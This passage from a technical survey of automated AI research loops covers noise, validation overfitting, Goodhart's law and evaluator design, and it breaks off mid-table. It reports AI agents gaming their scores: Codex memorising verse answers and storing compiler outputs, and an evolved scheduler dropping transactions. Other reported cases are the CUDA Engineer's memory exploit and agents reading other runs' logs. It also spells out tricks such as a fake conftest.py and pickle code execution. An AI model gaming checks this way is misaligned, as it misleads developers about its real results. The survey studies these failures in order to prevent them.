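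*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes changing seeds and narrowing the validation data as known ways that loops game a single score. The paper's system limits each experiment to one kind of change and records the prediction and the result on a card that cannot be altered.

### Agent designs chosen on three evaluations

In Gideoni and colleagues' experiment on designing agents, noise affected which candidate won as well as its score. Each candidate was a scaffold, a program that calls a language model several times to solve a problem. The problems came from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Search methods chose scaffolds by their accuracy on the 2024 questions, and the researchers tested the winners on the 2025 questions. Each score averaged only three evaluations, because one typically costs between $1 and $10.

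The researchers compared two evolutionary systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, with random sampling. They also tested a majority vote, which needs no search. It asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Every scaffold found by search was more than 10% less accurate on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. The majority vote lost only about 5%, which suggests that the 2025 questions were harder, but not hard enough to explain the scaffolds' whole drop. On the 2025 questions, the majority vote beat all the scaffolds.

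When the researchers evaluated the scaffolds ten times instead of three, the scaffolds' accuracy fell on the 2024 questions too. The search had used these same questions, so the difficulty of the 2025 questions could not have caused the drop. Random sampling had appeared to be the best search method, but its lead over ShinkaEvolve disappeared with ten evaluations. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had an estimated 49% chance of winning a single comparison.

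The optimizer's curse predicts an error of about this size. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 percentage points would take more than 20 times as many evaluations, which implies that it is around 2.2 points with three evaluations. Random sampling tried 50 scaffolds. If all 50 were equally good, the highest-scoring one would appear about 5 points better than it was. The scaffolds were not all equally good, so this is only a rough check.

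### Using one validation set too often

Even if every measurement were exactly repeatable, a loop could still report false gains, because a candidate can fit the validation set by chance.

Suppose a validation set consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about coin tosses, which nobody can predict. A loop writes 100 programs, each answering by a fixed but worthless rule. The programs get 50 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the best one gets about 62. It will get the same 62 every time the developer tests it on these questions, but it will answer only about half of any new questions correctly.

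The loop can get a much higher score by using the scores it already has. It takes the 100 programs and reverses all the answers of those that scored below 50, which raises the average score to about 54. Its next candidate gives the majority answer to each question and gets about 79 right, although it is still no better than guessing on new questions. The loop never had access to the correct answers, but each score contained a little information about them, and 100 scores were enough to recover many of them.

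A greedy loop uses the same information less efficiently. Each time it keeps a change because the change scored well, the next candidate depends a little more on that particular validation set. adlrocha reports that Karpathy acknowledged this risk for autoresearch.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

One way to protect a validation set is to reveal less about each score. Two methods from 2015 do this.

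Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout. The loop can examine the training data freely but can query the holdout data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

1. Thresholdout calculates the candidate's score on the training data and on the holdout data.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, and adds a little random noise to the comparison.
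3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training score.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

For example, suppose the threshold is 2 percentage points. If a candidate has an accuracy of 81% on the training data and 80% on the holdout data, the loop usually receives the training accuracy, 81%, which shows only that the two scores are close. A candidate that scores 95% on the training data and 80% on the holdout data has overfitted, so the loop receives a score near 80%, and the budget falls by one.

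The budget limits how many overfitted candidates the loop can test. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), this number grows at most with the square of the holdout set's size, so doubling the set allows about four times as many. A loop whose models memorise their training data would use up the budget quickly.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed their method for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit many programs and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their algorithm reports only clear improvements:

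1. The organiser chooses a minimum step, such as 0.01.
2. The Ladder calculates the loss of each submission on the holdout data.
3. If the loss is lower than the team's best reported loss by more than the step, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and reports it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, it reports the old best again.

Suppose the best reported loss is 0.20. A submission with a loss of 0.195 is reported as 0.20, and one with a loss of 0.186 is reported as 0.19. In the coin-toss example, most of the 100 programs would receive the old best score, so the loop couldn't identify which ones to reverse.

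The Ladder needs a lot of data if the reported scores have to be precise. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of examples needed to keep the error below *ε* grows roughly as

*M* / *ε*³,

where *M* is the number of accounts a participant holds. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data. A team of nine agents with a separate Ladder for each would resemble a participant with nine accounts, so it would be safer for the agents to share one.

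Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a stricter version on research agents. It tells the agent only whether a candidate beat the best so far. If an agent makes 50 submissions and the seventh improvement ends the search, there are about 14 million possible patterns of answers. For fixed training data and random choices, each pattern leads to one final model, so the agent could have produced at most 14 million models. Let *N* be the number of patterns, *n* the number of validation examples, and *δ* the accepted risk of error. The difference between the validation score and the true score is then at most

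√( ln(2*N*/*δ*) / (2*n*) ).

With 5,000 examples and a total risk of 5% split equally among the seven improvements, the limit is 4.7 percentage points for the final model. It is 2.4 points for the first improvement, which could not depend on any earlier answers, so the search only about doubles the uncertainty.

### How much overuse matters

Bertran and colleagues gave Claude agents eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification and training a language model. On held-out data, agents that received yes-or-no answers did as well as agents that received full scores, or slightly better. Even with full scores and up to several hundred iterations, the agents' validation and held-out results stayed close on all eight tasks.

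Bertran and colleagues summarise earlier studies of human researchers that agree with this result. In more than 100 competitions on the Kaggle website, public scores showed little sign of serious overfitting. When other researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over to the new ones.

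One possible explanation is that good training methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details about the validation set. To test this, Bertran and colleagues had a model summarise the agents' successful methods in at most 32 tokens, then gave the summaries to new agents that had no access to the validation data. The new agents came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

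In another experiment, agents could read the validation data and were told to raise the score at all costs. Some trained on the validation examples. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. New agents given short summaries could not reproduce any of those 38.

Hu and Tang found much more overfitting, even though their models couldn't train on the selection questions. When their loops chose instructions with the same 16 questions throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, which automatically improves prompts, had the same problem. When Hu and Tang started it from its own best program with 16 validation questions, it reported gains of 25 points on two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

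The size of the validation set probably explains most of the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 examples, and chance affects an average over 5,000 examples far less than an average over 16. For a loop like autoresearch, which also measures loss on a large amount of text, run-to-run noise is probably a more serious problem than noise from a small validation set.

### What the remedies cost

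To compare what different ways of reducing noise require, suppose that 99 of 100 changes are useless and one really lowers the loss by 0.002. The noise is 0.001, as before, and the developer knows the original program's loss precisely.

| Procedure | Training runs | Chance of choosing the real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Measure every candidate once and take the best | 100 | 32% |
| The same, but require a gain of at least 0.0033 | 100 | about 10% |
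| Measure every candidate ten times | 1,000 | nearly 100% |
| Measure every candidate once, then the best ten another ten times | 200 | about 76% |

Repeated runs are reliable but use a lot of machine time, because halving the noise requires four times as many runs. At five minutes each, 100 runs take about eight hours on one machine, and 1,000 runs take three and a half days.

Setting a minimum gain requires no extra runs. In this example, a minimum of 0.0033 lowers the chance of accepting any useless change to about 5%, but it also rejects the real improvement nine times out of ten.

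Staged evaluation avoids most of the repeat runs by re-evaluating only the promising candidates. If the real improvement misses the top ten, the best of the useless changes will show an average gain of only about 0.0005 in the second stage, so the developer can still reject that change. Gideoni and colleagues recommend this method for designing agents and estimate that re-evaluating the best 20% of candidates costs half as much as evaluating all of them more thoroughly. With this method and a more robust way of comparing candidates, random sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier ones and did about as well as a majority vote of ten.

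*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) combines all three remedies. Its loop first runs a fixed baseline with several seeds to measure the noise. It then gives each candidate one run that uses little compute, and treats any difference smaller than the noise as no change. Finally, it reruns the best candidate with new seeds and counts the improvement only if it clearly exceeds the noise.

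Stricter rules for accepting a new instruction don't always improve the final result. Hu and Tang tried choosing an instruction with half of the questions and confirming it with the other half. These loops ended 1.6 points below greedy ones on average, a difference that could be chance. Requiring a statistically significant gain was worse, lowering the result on the question-sorting task by 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another. The stricter rules rejected real improvements along with false ones. Greedy loops may also need less protection against luck than expected, because a lucky high score is already hard for later candidates to beat. Using more selection questions helped on the question-sorting task. With 256 instead of 16, the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but each measurement took 16 times as much computation. On the mathematics problems, the larger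 set made no clear difference.

Repeated runs can't correct for an overused validation set, because every run is scored on the same data. They also don't help with errors that recur in every measurement, such as the fault in the transaction-scheduling evaluator that Oved and colleagues used.

Fresh data corrects for overuse of the selection data, and a small amount may be enough. Hu and Tang measured the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, though that error is still as large as many real gains.

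*Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) similarly freezes the winning candidates when the search ends and evaluates them once on held-out data. A developer who dislikes the result and restarts the search needs new data for the next test, because the old result has influenced which candidates the loop will try.

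## Gains that exploit a badly specified objective

A lucky gain disappears when the developer measures the candidate again, but some false gains survive any number of repeats. In the sorting example, one candidate detects the evaluator's timing list and returns a stored answer. It takes 2 milliseconds every time, so ten more measurements would give the same result. The gain is false because the score doesn't measure what the developer wants.

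Without noise, a candidate's score has two parts:

score = intended value + specification error.

The intended value is what the candidate would score if the evaluator measured exactly what the developer wants. The specification error is the rest of the measured score. The sorting candidate appears to save 118 of the original 120 milliseconds on the test list, but it saves nothing on any other list, so its intended value is 0 and all 118 milliseconds are specification error.

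Timing this candidate on a new list would expose it. But if the evaluator fails to check part of the job, a candidate can skip that part on any data, old or new:

| Why the candidate scored well | Same data, new random seed | New data, same evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky measurement | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Memorised answers | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Work that the evaluator doesn't check | Gain remains | Gain remains |

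### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in past data tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant described four ways this can happen, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, occurs when the score and the objective are imperfectly correlated, so the candidate with the best score is usually less good than it looks. A basketball team that picked players by height alone would have this problem.

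In extremal Goodhart, the score correlates with the goal for ordinary candidates but not for extreme ones. The agent that sorted Amazon's books into groups raised its similarity score by making more groups, until many contained a single book.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the score and the objective are correlated but raising the score does not raise the objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length predicts quality, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

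In adversarial Goodhart, the system being optimised manipulates the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this as unlikely in its own experiments, because the models were too weak, but warns that later models might be capable of it. Some of the agents in the cases below were capable of manipulating their scores.

### When more search makes the result worse

Search can still help when the objective is badly specified. If intended values and errors follow independent bell curves with the same spread, about half of any high score comes from the intended value. In that case, candidates with higher scores are better on average, so more search helps.

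The outcome is different if a few candidates have very large errors. Suppose that the intended values of ordinary candidates follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their scores are accurate. One candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, which scores 100 but has an intended value of 0. The loop returns the candidate with the highest score:

| Candidates measured | Chance of at least one exploit | Average intended value of the winner |
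|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

Searching more candidates finds better ones, up to a point. With 10,000 candidates, one that exploits a flaw in the objective almost always scores highest, and the developer would do as well by picking a candidate at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. They were studying how developers train chatbots, but one of their results covers any search that accepts only candidates above a threshold. Let *V* be the intended value and *X* the specification error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*, so that extreme values are rare but not negligible. If *V* and *X* are independent, and *X* has a sufficiently heavier tail than *V*, then as the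 threshold *t* rises,

average of *V* among candidates with *V* + *X* ≥ *t* → average of *V* among all candidates.

This happens because a very high total nearly always comes from one extreme value rather than two fairly high ones, and the extreme value is much more likely to be the error. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and *V* has no upper limit, the average intended value instead rises without limit.

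Kwa and colleagues tested two models that score chatbot answers and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, meaning that extreme values were rare. Scores for programs may be riskier, because a program can use a single shortcut to skip nearly all the work.

Light tails are not enough to make a search safe, because the result also depends on the intended value *V* and the error *X* being independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only mediocre candidates, those within one standard deviation of the average, have any error. Their error follows a bell curve centered on zero but varies more than the intended values do. As a result, nearly all the candidates that pass a very high threshold are mediocre.

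The error in a measured score can also be largest where the intended value is lowest. For example, skipping most of its work makes a program both fast and useless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a case of this kind, in which stronger selection on the score pushes the intended value towards its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the strong form of the law. In the weak form, further optimisation is useless but not harmful.

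### An incomplete check: one transaction out of a hundred

The transaction-scheduling task that Oved and colleagues used has an evaluator with a fault of this kind. A program receives 100 database transactions and has to choose an order that finishes them as early as possible. The evaluator tests it on three such workloads, and if the total time is *T*, the score is

1,000,000 / (1 + *T*).

The evaluator checks that each schedule is a valid ordering of the transactions it contains, but not that all 100 transactions are included. So a schedule with only one transaction passes and finishes very early.

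| Procedure | Best score in 40 runs | Total time | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's best program scored about four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling one transaction per workload and ignoring the other 99. OpenEvolve's best program exploited the score less obviously, by completing two of the workloads and dropping about 45 transactions from the third. EvoX's program scored lowest of the three and was the only one that scheduled every transaction.

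Oved and colleagues remeasured the best program from every run, because the workloads are random and a program could score well once by luck. Remeasuring did not remove the exploit, which works on every workload.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction schedule. At that rate, a single run has a 5% chance of finding it, three runs have a 14% chance, and forty runs have a chance of

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

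Researchers often report one to three runs, so they would probably miss the fault. Oved and colleagues see this as a reason to do more runs, since a larger search also tests the evaluator. The rate is uncertain because it is based on only two cases.

The exploit affects the average score as well as the best one. AdaEvolve also had the highest average score per run, 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploits scored about 21,000, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put it last. Oved and colleagues kept the faulty scores so that others could compare them with earlier work. Adding a check that every transaction appears in the schedule would fix the evaluator.

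### Visible answers: memorising the verses

Askarbekuly and colleagues built a loop to recognise Quran verses in speech transcripts. It scored programs on recordings whose correct answers the agent could learn, which is a more familiar weakness.

The data came from 258 recordings that people had sent to a memorisation app. The score was the sum of three errors: one for identifying the verses, one for dividing the transcript between them, and one for failing to reject recordings that were not recitations. Lower scores were better, and the empty starting program scored 2.0. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each worked on the task three times with the same instructions.

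All six runs arrived at the same basic algorithm, which standardises the spelling, uses short word sequences to find the right chapter, and then aligns the transcript with the text. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with scores between 0.062 and 0.088. Codex was only moderately ahead after 13 experiments, at 0.026 to 0.044, but it continued and finished between 0.005 and 0.010.

Codex made much of this later progress by memorising answers. One of its programs contained a garbled transcript from the data, paired with the verse it came from. Askarbekuly and colleagues counted the different six-digit verse numbers written into each final program. Codex's programs contained 39, 19 and 41. Claude Code's contained none, and Claude Code had explicitly refused to add special cases for single recordings. Two of the Codex programs scored better than the answer key, which got 0.008 because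 two of its labels were inconsistent.

The instructions did not forbid any of this, and the set-up made it easy. The loop scored each program on the same recordings the agent was working with, and the failure report printed the correct verse for every mistake.

For a second study, the researchers split the recordings into 151 that the agents could use and 107 that were held out. They removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the held-out data, and isolated the runs from one another. They wrote down their predictions before starting. Codex's programs no longer contained memorised verse numbers.

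| Average score (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Held-out recordings, without the rejection error | 0.121 | 0.085 |

As predicted, Codex's score fell much more than Claude Code's from the visible to the held-out recordings. The ranking also reversed on the full held-out score, but only because one Codex run accepted a recording that was not a recitation. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so this mistake lowered the run's score by 0.5. On the rest of the task, Codex's programs were better on average and more consistent. After the first study, the researchers had expected the opposite. Codex's extra experiments on the visible recordings seem not to have helped it on new ones, but they did no harm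 either.

Askarbekuly and colleagues made all four changes together, so they can't tell which one stopped the memorisation. Three runs per agent on one task are also weak evidence of how Claude Code and Codex behave elsewhere.

The loop still produced a useful program. The app's old system, which its developers had built by hand over several months, had an error score of 0.760 on the held-out recordings. The agents' best program scored 0.079 and has replaced it, with the old system as an automatic fallback. The researchers describe this as a tenfold improvement, but 0.5 of the old system's error came from one recording that it failed to reject. On the rest of the task, the new program's error was about a third of the old system's. The developers also had no chance to optimise the old system for this score, although they had tuned it on about 20 of the recordings.

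### Five rules for running agents unattended

The agents also found information besides the answers in the failure reports. During early attempts at the second study, a Codex run used a shared version-control database to read the first study's logs and a Claude Code run's unfinished solution. Claude Code twice saved advice for "future runs on this repo" in its long-term memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs and restarted them.

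They drew five rules from these problems:

1. Keep some evaluation data away from the loop. The researchers, not the agent, should score the final program on it and report the difference from the visible score.
2. Leave correct answers out of the feedback. A failure report can show the input and the program's answer.
3. Give each run a fresh copy of the files, without shared history, earlier logs or test data. An instruction not to look is not enough.
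4. Check the agent's own memory and settings after every run, because they can carry information into the next one.
5. Report the parts of a score separately, and write down predictions before the experiment. The single missed rejection shows why an overall score can mislead.

The agents also helped correct the data. Both flagged the same recording as probably mislabelled and declined to fit it, and a person later confirmed the labelling error.

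### A faulty measurement: the AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming these processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system translated operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into working kernels, then used an evolutionary loop to make them faster. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed both implementations.

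The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a public benchmark, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. The project page highlighted much larger gains, including one of 381 times. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing PyTorch's answers.

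Outside analysts then failed to confirm the speed-ups. By 24 February Sakana AI had issued a correction, which said the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, as well as other exploits in the tasks. The company apologised for the oversight, strengthened its evaluator and promised a revised paper.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper about training a model to write kernels, explains a memory fault in KernelBench that lets an incomplete kernel pass. Suppose PyTorch computes 1,000 correct numbers and then releases the memory that holds them. The candidate kernel allocates memory for its own output and receives the same block, which still contains the correct numbers. If the kernel computes only the first 10 numbers, the evaluator still finds 1,000 correct ones, and the kernel is very fast because it did 1% of the work. Running the candidate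 before PyTorch prevents this.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that the benchmark's random tests also did not cover different input shapes or memory layouts, and shows a faulty kernel that passed. On some tasks the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could dominate them, which makes a comparison with a fixed tolerance almost meaningless. AlphaEvolve exploited approximate checks in mathematics in much the same way.

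In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in which they ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some exploits had produced fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. A single fake speed-up of 120 times would raise the average across 200 tasks by about 0.6, so a few extreme errors can account for much of a result.

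Some of the improvement was real. Lange and colleagues also built a new benchmark that tests each kernel on several inputs and times it in several ways. On this benchmark, the system made some operations up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a newer system with the original kernels, using Sakana AI's public archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, the researchers had to check the passing kernels from fastest to slowest, rejecting any that gamed the benchmark, until they found one that did not.

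### How common this is

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the problem on 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, each of which covers a single feature. Hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, for instance, the visible tests join two tables, group rows and filter groups in separate queries, while a hidden test does all three in one. The measure is

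gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

A reference program passes every test on each task, so a gap of zero is possible. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent with several other models.

Nearly all the agents' programs did very well on the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none reached zero. Claude Code, which had memorised nothing in the verse study, had average gaps of about 43 to 48 points here.

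A rule for choosing which version to keep can favour an exploit over a real solution. In one case, Codex had to write a C compiler, and AIDE's tree search chose which version to develop. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it because it scored higher on the visible tests.

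Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written each feature separately, and the features failed when a test combined them. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, but much of it comes from incomplete software that the visible tests didn't catch. Adding tests that combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, richer tests increased the gap by 25 points, which suggests that the agent was also unable to do the task.

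Human supervision does not remove this problem if the tests leave out something the program should do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler under continuous supervision, and the compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, and the standard suite includes no such programs.

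An earlier experiment by the same researchers gave even higher rates. It used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, with 100 steps per run. On 43 KernelBench tasks, 73.8% of the optimisations made a kernel faster on its own without speeding up the training of a full model. On ten difficult algorithm problems, 46.8% raised the score on the visible cases but not on the full set. The gap between the visible and real success rates on KernelBench grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100, which is consistent with long searches increasingly selecting for error.

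These rates probably overstate how often agents cheat. If a kernel accounts for 1% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 0.5%, which is easy to miss. And a program that does well on a few visible cases may have done so by chance.

Rates are lower in tests that look for explicit exploits. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers, raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9% in Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, which Zhao and colleagues cite. NIST, the US standards agency, also warns that models may learn such exploits during training.

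AI companies have released stronger models since these experiments. The SpecBench trend suggests that programs written by these models will have fewer gaps, but the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test showed that ability alone doesn't stop a model from inflating a score.

### Whether agents recognise what they are doing

Sometimes agents clearly know what they are doing, as both agents in Epoch AI's test did. Claude Code refused to memorise single recordings, which shows that it could tell a general rule from a special case. Codex could hardly have built its table of stored compiler outputs by accident, though that doesn't show whether it considered the table a violation of the task. An agent that writes database features separately may not realise that anything is wrong.

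Recognising an exploit in someone else's work is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark of 517 agent transcripts, covering 54 types of exploit, on which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the exploits.

Their earlier experiment tested whether reflection helps. At certain points, the loop gave the model its past changes and scores and prompted it to judge whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If the model answered yes, later prompts included that warning.

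| When the model reflected | False gains on KernelBench | False gains on algorithm problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Chance may explain part of the KernelBench result, since there is no obvious reason why reflection after 15% of steps would help when reflection after 10% or 20% does not. Reflection after each improvement had opposite effects on the two benchmarks. The warnings also did not affect the keep rule, which still selected the solution with the highest visible score even when the model had identified that solution as an exploit.

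## Designing a score that holds up under search

A developer can prevent many false gains by changing the evaluator, the agent's access to files or the way the loop selects candidates. Making these changes can take longer than the search itself. Anthropic sees designing evaluations as the new bottleneck in research like its weak-to-strong study.

### Defining a valid candidate

An evaluator should check everything a candidate must do. For the sorting routine, it must check that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. If it checked only the order, a routine that always returns an empty list would pass, since an empty list has nothing out of order.

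*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, looks for such omissions in the graders of research tasks. In one task, an agent has to make a language model serve requests faster. The score covers speed and delay but not the quality of the answers, so a program can return made-up tokens almost instantly and still pass. In another, a simulated robot has to learn to hop, but it can collect about 1,000 points per attempt by standing still, because the score includes a bonus for staying upright. A developer could close these gaps by comparing a sample of answers with the original model's and by requiring the robot to cover a minimum distance.

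Testing the evaluator before the search starts also helps. AutoBenchmark, a system by Li and colleagues in which agents build benchmarks, first runs a reference solution and sends the benchmark back for repair if the solution scores below 0.9 out of 1. This catches impossible tasks. A developer can also submit a deliberately incomplete program. If it passes, the check is too lenient.

The instructions can also state what counts as cheating. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely hacked the score when the instructions explicitly forbade it, but did not report a rate. A check in code is more dependable than a warning, because an agent can ignore a warning, as the one in Amazon's book-recommendation project repeatedly did.

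### Protecting the evaluator

*TDAD* made its evaluation script read-only, which stops an agent from editing the script but not from inflating the score in other ways. Many Python projects run their tests with pytest, a program that automatically loads files named conftest.py from the project. An agent can leave every test unchanged and add a nine-line conftest.py that reports each test as passed.

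*BenchShield* (2026) describes a similar weakness in evaluators that open a file the agent has saved in Python's pickle format. Opening such a file can run code stored in it, so the agent can run its own code while the evaluator calculates the score. It is safer to run the candidate in a separate container and pass only plain data to the evaluator. A program that packs 26 circles, for example, needs to pass only 78 numbers.

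*BenchShield* reports reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent transcripts (69%), and 80 of those 314 contained more than one independent exploit. The ordinary records of a run almost never showed whether an exploit had affected the score, so the paper recommends checking the evaluator before a run and recording detailed evidence during it. The 69% comes from one collection of transcripts, and it doesn't measure how many exploits these steps would prevent.

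### Isolating the runs

A developer might launch three runs to find out how reliable a result is. If the second and third runs have access to the first run's notes, all three scores may be similar only because the later runs copied the first result. In the second verse-recognition experiment, the researchers had to discard runs for this reason.

Isolated agents cannot build on each other's discoveries. Anthropic's nine agents shared their findings on purpose. A developer can let agents share findings within a team and isolate the teams from one another, as long as each team's result counts as a single run.

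A decoy can reveal whether an agent takes advantage of a leak. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants material such as a leaked solution in the agent's environment and records whether the agent opens it. Every recorded case is a real access, but an agent that cheats in some other way counts as honest, so the measured rate is a minimum for how often agents cheat.

There is little evidence of how much isolation helps by itself. Askarbekuly and colleagues introduced it together with three other changes.

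### Keeping the selecting score hidden

Even a well-protected evaluator reveals information through its scores. To limit this, a developer can show the agent one score and decide what to keep using a second score, computed on data the agent cannot see.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in AIDE², a loop that improves a research agent by rewriting its code. They work at Weco AI, which develops the agent, so they were evaluating their own product.

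AIDE² consists of one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent *a* works on a task such as training a model. It proposes each candidate after seeing the earlier ones and their visible scores:

*x*ᵢ = *a*(*x*₀, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁; visible scores).

When the budget for the task runs out, the agent submits one candidate. A hidden evaluation then gives this candidate a score *p*ₜ on data the agent has not seen. The agent's grade is its average hidden score over all *T* tasks:

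*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) Σ *p*ₜ.

In the outer loop, the candidates are themselves research agents. A second agent, *A*, reads the earlier versions and their grades, and rewrites the best one:

*a*ₖ = *A*(*a*₀, …, *a*ₖ₋₁; grades).

AIDE² keeps a new version only if its grade is the highest so far. Every version gets the same amount of money per task, so a version can't get a higher grade by spending more.

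Suppose the current agent averages 0.75 on the visible scores and 0.72 on the hidden ones. A rewrite of the agent that fits its programs more closely to the visible data averages 0.84 and 0.70. A loop that selected on visible scores would keep this rewrite, but AIDE² would reject it because its hidden average is lower.

In an eight-day run, AIDE² started from a simplified version of AIDE and proposed 99 rewrites. The tasks covered machine learning, contest-style algorithms and the design of AI agents. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

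The rejected rewrites are the most direct evidence for hiding the grade. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the visible score. But some of these may have been real improvements that got a low grade by chance, and Srikanth and colleagues did not run a comparison loop that selected on visible scores.

The number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence. Two further runs accepted two and four, so the three runs averaged 4.3. If all 99 rewrites had been exactly as good as the original, noise alone would have led to about 4.2 acceptances, by the same calculation as for the 100 useless training changes. The search can also still gradually overfit to the selection tasks, because the grade is hidden only from the agent under test, and the outer agent sees it after every rewrite.

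### Testing the winner on untouched data

Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. ALE-Bench uses optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench is the set of 18 tasks from Zou and colleagues. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any used in the selection.

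| Benchmark (higher is better) | Starting agent | Version from step 47 | Version from step 85 | Human-built agent |
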